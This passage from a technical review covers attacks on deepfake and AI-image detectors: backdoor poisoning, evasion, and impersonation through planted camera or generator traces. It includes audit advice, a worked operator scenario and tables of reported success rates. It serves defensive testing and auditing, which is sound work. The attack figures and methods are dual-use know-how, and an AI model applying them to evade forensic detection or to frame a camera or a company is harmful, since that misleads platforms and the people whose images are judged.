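None of the tests so far would find a backdoor. A ResNet-50 detector that Yuan and colleagues poisoned was 99.0% accurate on ordinary faces, against 97.3% for the same design without poisoning. Trying out trigger patterns is hopeless, because the passcode has 100 bits, or about 10³⁰ possible values, and wrong passcodes rarely worked. After training their trigger network on FaceForensics++, they used it to poison two other face collections, and the attack succeeded 93–100% of the time with false labels. If one collection from a supplier is found to be poisoned, the supplier's other collections are suspect too.

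The audit should list who supplied each group of images, who labelled them, and whether the files still match their recorded hashes. It should cover the photographs used to set the threshold as well as the training set. Spot checks are less useful than they seem, because people mostly failed to recognise poisoned images in the studies described earlier. If 5% of a training set is poisoned, a random sample of 100 images will contain at least one poisoned image 99.4% of the time, but the reviewer may not notice it.

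The developer can also run trigger inversion and, if the budget allows, retrain without one supplier's images. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the detector is free of poisoning, so the report should list the searches without drawing that conclusion.

### Impersonation in both directions

*AI-generated Image Detection* applies its attacks to both fakes and real images, and testers of any real-versus-fake detector should do the same. The tester adds camera traces to fakes and counts how many the detector accepts as real. The tester also runs real photographs through several public autoencoders and counts how many the detector flags, using the untouched photographs as the control. This second test is easy to include because it needs no optimisation.

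Attribution tools need a test for every source they can name, because an average over randomly chosen targets can hide one company or camera that is easy to frame. The tester should also work out how often a random wrong answer would name the target. For sensor fingerprints, the tester should plant a copied fingerprint and check whether the triangle test detects it.

### Reporting the limits

In *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, the detector caught 95.2% of fakes after reconstruction attacks and 81.6% under transfer attacks with the largest perturbation. The claim is limited because, as the second section explained, the threat model excludes attacks optimised against the detector itself. But the paper's introduction calls the tested attacks "adaptive", so someone who reads only the opening pages could think the team claims more than it later defends.

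A good report of test results fits in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "At a threshold that flags 5% of our readers' photographs, the detector caught 81% of fakes from six generators, and 12% of them after a white-box attack with a budget of 4/255. We did not test generators released since June, attacks that use repeated queries, or photographs passed through an autoencoder. We could not trace the origin of a third of the real training images."

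### Why success rates can't be ranked across papers

An attack success rate of 80% in one paper may describe a less dangerous attack than 20% in another, because the two papers may be measuring different things. Yao and Juarez count the share of correctly attributed images that the attack changes. The RAID team instead defines success as the relative loss of AUC:

success rate = (AUC before − AUC after) / AUC before

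Under this definition, an attack that reduces a perfect detector to guessing has a success rate of only 50%. The detector's performance before the attack also matters. RAID's attack had a success rate of only 20.0% against the detector Effort, but it lowered Effort's AUC from 0.70 to 0.56, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Differences in the images matter just as much. In the test by Mavali and colleagues, the commercial service HIVE caught 96% of fakes before the attack and 84% after it. In the RAID team's test, it caught 60% before the attack and 44% after it. The drops of 12 and 16 points are similar, but the first is about an eighth of HIVE's original detection rate and the second is more than a quarter. The images and attacks differed, and the service may have changed between the tests.

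Even within one study, a success rate is misleading without the detector's accuracy. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez attacked only images that each method had already attributed correctly, so

share still correct = accuracy × (1 − success rate)

The most accurate method, which uses features learned by a ResNet-50, was right on 98.47% of images, but removal through a surrogate succeeded on 78.19% of those. The method is therefore still right on about 21% of images after the attack (0.9847 × 0.2181). The method based on the noise left after denoising was right on only 66.67% of images, but the attack succeeded on 9.55% of those, so it is still right on about 60%, almost three times the share for the ResNet-50 method. Even if the attack's success rate against the ResNet-50 method were one standard deviation lower, that method would be right on only about 40%.

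A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee high accuracy under attack either. The same attack succeeded on only 13.49% of images against the method that counts over- and under-exposed pixels. But that method was right on only 23.81% of images before the attack, so its accuracy afterward is also about 21%. If the attacker has full access, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 and denoising methods falls to zero, because white-box removal succeeded every time. The calculation assumes that the attack never corrects a wrong attribution. It also uses the surrogate success rates, which are too high for an attacker with a single attempt.

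Rankings of detectors are more reliable when one team runs every detector on the same images under the same attacks. *AI-generated Image Detection* did this for five forensic detectors and four that look for a watermark embedded by the generator. The watermark detectors did better both with and without attacks, but they can't detect images from a generator that adds no watermark.

### What an operator would see

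Suppose a platform receives 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes with a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows the effects of three hypothetical attacks. The evasion attack cuts the detection rate to 20%. The impersonation attack adds traces of synthetic generation to real photographs and raises the false alarm rate to 30%. In the backdoor attack, 20 of the fakes carry a trigger that always makes the detector classify them as real.

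| Situation | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged images that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 45 | 140 | 68% |
| Evasion | 20 | 45 | 65 | 31% |
| Implanted synthetic traces | 95 | 270 | 365 | 26% |
| Backdoor on 20 fakes | 76 | 45 | 121 | 63% |

Evasion cuts the number of flagged images by more than half, which an operator could mistake for a drop in fakes. Overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 87.5%, because 90% of the images are real and the detector still classifies those as before.

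Implanted traces have the opposite effect: reviewers get 2.6 times as many images to check, and 270 real photographs come under suspicion instead of 45. The share of flagged images that are fake is about as low as under evasion, so the operator could not identify the attack from that figure alone, but could from the true positive rate and the false alarm rate.

The backdoor is the hardest to notice. The detector misses 24 fakes instead of 5, but it still detects 95% of fakes in a clean test because none of them carries the trigger. The total of 121 flagged images is also weak evidence of an attack. If the platform normally flags 14% of its images, a total that low would occur by chance in about one batch in twenty.

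### Reported effects of the three classes

The conditions in this table differ too much to rank the attacks by the last column. The table is more useful for finding rows whose conditions resemble a given threat model.

| Class | Attack and study | Conditions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | White-box, Carlini and Farid | One detector of synthetic images; ℓ2 change of 0.1; 5% false alarm rate | True positive rate of 0.1% |
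| Evasion | White-box, Jiang and colleagues | Three reconstruction detectors; budget of 8/255; real and fake images attacked | Accuracy close to 0% |
| Evasion | Transfer, *RAID* | Five independent detectors; seven surrogates; budget of 16/255; no processing | AUC from 0.70–0.93 to 0.15–0.67 |
| Evasion | Transfer, Mavali and colleagues | HIVE; about 200 images; real and fake images attacked | Fakes caught from 96% to 84%; false alarms from 1% to 48% |
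| Poisoning | Random relabelling, Cao and Gong | 25% of about 933,000 training labels | Accuracy down by 0.04 |
| Poisoning | Backdoor with false labels, Cao and Gong | 5% of training faces altered; trigger on every test face | True positive rate of 0 |
| Poisoning | Backdoor with correct labels, Yuan and colleagues | 5% of training faces poisoned, plus 25% decoys; eight detectors | 90.1–97.7% of fakes with the trigger pass; clean accuracy changes by less than 2 points |
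| Impersonation | Copied sensor fingerprint, Li, Luo and colleagues | Four cameras; photographs from the victim's camera; stronger of two settings | Camera identification accepts at least 97% of forgeries |
| Impersonation | Camera model traces (SpoC), Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues | Ten candidate models; no access to the detector | 55.6–73.4% of synthetic images attributed to the chosen model |
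| Impersonation | Generator's trace, Yao and Juarez | 12 candidate generators; changes of up to about 6 grey levels | 98–100% success against four of 14 methods with full access; 8.6% on average with a surrogate |
| Impersonation | Pass through an autoencoder, Pandey | Real photographs; no optimisation | 15–25% flagged by classifiers trained on generated images; 50–98% by classifiers trained on such copies |
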